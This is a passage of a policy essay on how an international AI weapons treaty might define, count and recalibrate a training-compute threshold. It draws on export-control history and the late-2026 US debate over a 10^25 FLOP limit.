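Two honest inspectors can calculate different compute totals even for the same finished model. The usual formula gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for O'Brien and colleagues' models, but they counted 3.1 × 10^22, or 39 percent more, mainly because they saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. A developer with more memory could train the same model with fewer operations. A treaty therefore has to specify whether repeated calculations count toward the total.

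The parties to a treaty would also have to decide whether to count failed runs. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If a treaty also counted failed runs, it might cover one model and exempt an identical one whose developer succeeded on the first attempt. But if it ignored them, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, call it a failure and start a "new" run from the saved parameters. The parties could close that loophole by counting every operation that helped to set the final parameters, including those from earlier runs.

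Fine-tuning by other people is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the 2023 US executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU counts it if it happens before deployment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a third approach in California's SB 1047, which treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

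No such limit would catch the small amount of training needed to undo a filter. The most compute-intensive case in the study by Maiwald and colleagues took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a million times less than SB 1047's figure and 4,000 times less than the 10^23 limit on post-training in MIRI's draft. The rule in *Keep the Future Human* counts the original model's compute toward a fine-tuned model's total, so every version of a covered model would also be covered, however little compute its new owner added. This rule would close the gap, but it would extend the treaty to every small firm that adapts a large open-weight model for its own use.

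A compute threshold also needs a rule on whether safety work counts toward it. The filtering by O'Brien and colleagues increased the compute of a training run by at most 0.83 percent. The AI Act counts only compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which seems to exclude filtering. A treaty could copy that wording so that developers near the threshold don't skip filtering to stay under it.

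### Where the first-filter defence breaks down

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a threshold is only a first filter, so it can be crude as long as the consequences of crossing it impose little burden and are not final. They suggest regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. They defend thresholds mainly for general-purpose models.

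A capability test can clear a model whose developer has filtered its training data well. Other parties may still want to know about the model because its owner could retrain it cheaply, which is a good reason for a compute threshold to cover models that test as harmless.

The tenfold margin also helps catch some models that would otherwise be missed, such as one whose post-training is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. But it would be too small for a model whose post-training is worth a 20-fold increase, or for the distilled model in the example above, which is 55 times below the EU's threshold if the teacher's compute isn't counted. It also wouldn't help with a tool like RoseTTAFold.

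The defence also depends on a second stage that the other parties trust to identify harmless models. If rival states have no such stage, every harmless model above the threshold remains subject to the obligations, and a ban on such models would be permanent.

How well training compute tracks weapons-relevant capability depends on whom the treaty is meant to stop. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs explanations and advice, which come mainly from general-purpose models, and the most capable of these have usually taken a lot of compute to train. A state weapons programme has experts who can use specialised tools, combine them with secret data and retrain a filtered model, so compute is a much poorer guide to what AI could do for the programme.

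## How a treaty would recalibrate its threshold

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As training methods improve, a dangerous model takes less compute to train, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because developers keep buying more chips, so training runs that were rare when the parties signed become routine and inspectors have more models to examine.

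MIRI faced the same conflict when it chose its limits. It acknowledges that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run, but it chose the lower limit and gave ease of monitoring little weight. Parties that have to pay for the inspectors may give it more.

### How many models a fixed number would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed the two best-known thresholds. It draws on records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and assumes that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. It also assumes that developers would use 40 percent of that compute to train models for release, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and would divide that share between large and small models much as they had before.

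| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP averages about 37 new models a year, with more in the later years. A relative threshold would cover a much steadier number. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35.

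These figures may be too low, because the database is more likely to include well-known models. They also don't show how many models the EU would regulate, since its law doesn't cover models that developers offer only outside the EU, such as in China. A treaty that China joined would cover those models too.

The forecast also gives a rough idea of how many more models a lower threshold would cover. In Kumar and Manning's data, the models in each tenfold range of training compute together use about ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so each range contains roughly the same number of models. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would therefore add about 15 notable models a year, plus an unknown number of obscure ones.

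Any count for 2026 relies on outside estimates, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its models from that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a partial check. The forecast for 10^26 may therefore be too high, at least if other developers have also improved their models without much larger runs. The disclosure is little help in checking the forecast for 10^25, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25.

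### Thresholds that follow the largest run

Parties can set a relative threshold without test results, because they only need to know the size of the largest training run. The number of covered models also stays small enough for inspectors to plan their work. But the threshold rises with the largest run, regardless of the point at which models become dangerous.

A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, can quickly exceed the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. Suppose a treaty begins with its relative threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the level at which models become dangerous at that time. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold reaches 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP after two years. If efficiency also triples every year, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over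 the same period, so the threshold is 144 times too high.

*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation.

A relative threshold can also miss frontier models. Some outside observers guess that the largest training run of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP. If they are right, a threshold at a tenth of that would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

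States could also manipulate a threshold tied to the largest declared training run. A state with spare chips could train a single enormous, wasteful model to raise the threshold for everyone. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $7 billion, which a large government could afford if it wanted to exempt its other models. A state that hid its largest run would keep the threshold lower than it should be, which would burden its rivals. Using the fifth-largest declared run instead would make it more expensive to raise the threshold but would not address hidden runs.

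Relative thresholds are also a poor fit for a ban. If nobody may train a model larger than the present largest, the threshold becomes a fixed number. Relative thresholds work better for deciding which training runs must be declared, perhaps combined with a fixed number so that the treaty covers any model above the lower of the two.

### The evidence a new number would need

Setting the threshold by danger requires knowing what models trained with different amounts of compute can do. If evaluators had full access to the evidence, they would run the weapons tests on these models, find the smallest training run that produced a dangerous one, and set the threshold somewhat below it. They would repeat this every year or so as methods improved.

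Rival states can't recalibrate a threshold together, because that takes the tests they refuse to share. A compute threshold lets inspectors decide whether a model is covered without seeing a weapons test, but negotiators can't use it to work out whether 10^25 is a better number than 10^24. MIRI also points out that test results often fail to predict what a model does in the real world. Publishing every test would therefore not settle where the threshold should be, although secrecy makes that scientific question harder.

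#### Aggregate results

A state might release the totals from its capability tests without the questions. For example, it could report that 3 of the 12 models it tested between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP reached its danger level, which would reveal almost nothing about how to make a weapon.

It also reveals little about where the threshold belongs. If those 12 models were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Larger samples would help, but there aren't many models of this size. Repeated totals can also give away individual results. If the state reports 4 of 13 after testing one more model, everyone knows that the new model reached the danger level. If anyone can download that model, terrorists can learn from the announcement which one to use. Publishing once a year would make this less likely but would slow the response.

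The other parties would still have to trust the test. As with proxy tasks, two states could check each other by running their own secret tests on the same open-weight models, then comparing the smallest training run that each found had produced a dangerous model. If their results were similar, the parties would have a reasonable basis for a new threshold. Unless developers had declared their models' training compute to inspectors, it would have to be estimated, which would add further error.

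#### Public benchmarks

Public tests can't show when a model becomes dangerous, but they can show how much less compute developers need for the same general performance. The parties could use them as follows:

1. At signing, the parties agree on a threshold and choose a published model trained with about that much compute as a reference.
2. Every year, they look for the smallest declared run that matches the reference model on agreed public benchmarks.
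3. If that run used a third of the reference model's compute, they divide the threshold by three.

Under this method the parties have to judge danger only once, when they choose the reference. The method may suit a treaty with a different aim from MIRI's. MIRI distinguishes its own aim, preventing superintelligence, from the aim of preventing any advance past the current frontier, which might appeal to someone worried about job losses. Negotiators with the second aim could keep every new model below the reference without deciding how dangerous the reference is.

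The parties would need reliable figures for runs below the threshold to tell whether it has become too high. A treaty with only one threshold would not collect these figures, but MIRI's draft would, because it requires developers to declare runs far smaller than those it bans.

Coaching would still be a problem, since it would make progress look slower and keep the threshold high. Weapons skills may also improve faster than the general performance that the benchmarks measure.

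Researchers could also try to predict what larger runs would produce. They know fairly well how pretraining loss falls as compute grows if algorithms and data stay the same, but they would still have to connect loss to a real ability. MIRI points out that solid predictions may become possible if a halt stops progress on both algorithms and data. Forecasts would therefore be most reliable under the treaty that restricts research most tightly, while a treaty that leaves research free would need recalibration more often and have less reliable forecasts to base it on.

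#### One-way national advice

A government could tell the others what it thinks the compute threshold should be without sharing the test results behind its estimate. Governments already act on warnings from foreign intelligence services without seeing the sources. This arrangement would take the least effort and would probably be the fastest in an emergency.

The advice is most believable when following it would disadvantage the state that gives it. If the American government asked for a lower threshold that would cover ten American models and one Chinese model, Beijing would have some reason to take the request seriously, but not if the numbers were reversed. A state can also back up some warnings with a demonstration, though not a warning that a model can help make a nerve agent. To show what a model can do in cyber operations, it could let a rival choose a piece of ordinary software and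 have the model look for unknown flaws in it.

Advice to raise the threshold deserves less trust than advice to lower it, because no demonstration can prove that a model lacks an ability.

More domestic disclosure would give everyone better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulators may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. California responds by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks, then using what it learns to improve the rules. It went further in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. A foreign government could learn a good deal from published summaries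 of such tests, though probably not the results on weapons.

### Moving the number for advantage

A party could use secret findings as a pretext for moving the threshold in its own favor. Suppose State A's training methods are three times as efficient as State B's, but A can train models with at most 10^25 FLOP, while B can use 10^26. With a limit of 10^26, B's best model has 3.3 times as much effective compute as A's. With a limit of 10^25, A's has three times as much as B's. A therefore has an incentive to announce that its classified tests found a serious danger in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and B has an incentive to announce that its own tests found none.

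Each side could reach the answer that suits it without inventing a result. It could choose its pass mark, how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities, or when it reports, and still sincerely believe the answer.

With more parties, the treaty could use the median of their proposals. If five states propose 2, 4, 5, 8 and 20 × 10^24 FLOP, the median is 5 × 10^24. The state that proposed 20 would gain nothing by proposing 2,000, because the median would not change. But three allies could set the threshold at any level by proposing the same number, and a median isn't useful in a treaty that depends mainly on the United States and China. Few other states could run a good secret test, so many of the other proposals would reflect alliances.

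Lowering the threshold only temporarily would reduce the damage from a false alarm. Any major party could lower it for six months by citing secret evidence, and the change would then lapse unless another party's tests supported it. The state that invoked the rule would have to stop its own affected runs first. A state that was behind could still use the rule to gain six months, so the treaty would have to limit how often any party could invoke it. Raising the threshold would require every party's agreement. Sealed tests could eventually replace some of this bargaining, if the hardware proves secure enough for rivals to rely on.

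### Who would change the number

The EU has the clearest existing procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a "delegated act", a change to the technical details of a law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can go up or down.

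The procedure is of limited use to a weapons treaty. The Act's underlying standard is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the Commission can recalibrate by comparing models with one another, without having to find the point at which a model can help make a weapon. The member states have also already accepted the Commission's authority over many subjects, and the United States and China would be unlikely to grant similar authority to any common body.

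MIRI's draft makes the treaty's own technical body responsible for keeping the limits current. MIRI says the limits can be modified as needed and invites exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A standing body could respond faster than a conference of governments, but its staff would face the same lack of evidence unless they could run weapons tests themselves or rely on results from member states. If they used national results, the states with the best tests would have the most influence over a supposedly neutral threshold.

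California's experience suggests that politicians are reluctant to delegate the power to update a threshold even within one jurisdiction. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board's approval, according to a California Legislature summary. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power so that the bill would keep up with technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The California Assembly (2025) later listed the removal of that power among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must instead recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update its definitions.

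With an automatic schedule, the parties would not have to agree on a new threshold every year. The treaty could divide the threshold by three annually, the rate that MIRI cites for past efficiency gains. But the parties could choose the wrong rate. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If it only doubles each year, the threshold will be about 3.4 times too low.

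A schedule can also lower the threshold only so far before hobbyists and other ordinary users might cross it by accident. MIRI set its Monitored Threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly to avoid this. A threshold that began at 10^25 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 in about 6.3 years.

Lowering the threshold on a schedule, unless the parties agree to hold it, has a political advantage. If every change needs unanimous consent, a party that prefers the existing threshold can keep it by refusing to agree. Under a schedule, that party has to produce evidence that the existing threshold is still safe. This seems the better default for a treaty about weapons, though it would make states more cautious about signing.

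### Export limits on fast computers

The United States spent years adjusting a similar threshold. During and after the Cold War, it restricted exports of fast computers because they could help design nuclear weapons, break codes and simulate aircraft. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 they raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year they sorted countries into tiers. The table shows the speed above which civilian buyers in China and Russia's tier needed an individual licence.

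| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, with most of the increase in the last two and a half. Ordinary business computers kept reaching it, and computer makers complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The military uses were no less dangerous and needed no less secrecy than before, and a computer fast enough for a particular weapons calculation in 1995 was still fast enough for it in 2002.

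*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the American government, argued that a useful limit had to lie between the speed of the fastest computers too common to control and the lowest speed that an important military task required. Once the common computers were fast enough for the task, no limit would work. The study published estimates of the speeds that various military tasks needed, which shows that governments can sometimes release a useful summary of secret work.

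In practice, the later decisions depended mainly on how widely available computers were. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, criticised the 2002 increase because the administration had relied on claims that such machines would soon be widely available and had not properly analysed their military uses.

Changing the limit eventually stopped being enough, because buyers could connect many unrestricted computers into one powerful cluster and the old formula suited newer processors badly. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance" and set a new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, which officials have also raised several times.

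The controls on AI chips went through the same process more quickly. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing and communication speed. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip with reduced communication speed, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later US officials stopped these sales by replacing the communication limit with a limit on processing power per unit of chip area.

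The US government made all of these changes without needing China's agreement, although Congress slowed the process by requiring 180 days' notice before certain increases, a period it cut to 60 days in 2000. A treaty would face the same pressure from industry and the same problem of redefinition, and rivals would also have to consent. The pressure to raise the threshold should, if anything, be stronger under a treaty, because an export limit that is too low costs a country sales, while a treaty threshold that is too low also restricts its own developers.

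### The dispute over 10^25 in late 2026

The same pressure appeared in the American debate over the scope Anthropic proposed for federal rules. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that safety advocates widely criticised the draft as too weak.

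David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the threshold was too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post of 17 October in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the proposed number is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

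Amodei had already answered the charge that regulation protects incumbents. 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026) reported that he said in August that Anthropic's proposals constrain the leading companies and favour their challengers. The example it reported was SB 53, described as completely exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. That overstates the exemption, because any developer of a frontier model must report serious incidents, whatever its revenue, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. The $500 million figure defines the "large" developers.

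Anthropic's federal framework also has financial criteria, which would exempt most start-ups even if they trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. If the final bill kept those criteria, Sacks's objection would apply mainly to companies that were already large.

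The company's stronger answer was its December disclosure about training compute, which implies that many leading models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred times, so raising it to 10^26 would exempt some of the models the rules are meant to cover. Sacks is still right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 will cover many more developers over time, and Kumar and Manning's forecast supports this.

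Treaty negotiators could not easily adopt Anthropic's remedy, because a rival state can't reliably check a company's revenue or research budget. They could instead keep the first obligation light, as in the two-stage design, so that a small developer would have to do little more than declare a run's size and location. Each state would then have less reason to argue for a higher threshold to protect its own start-ups.
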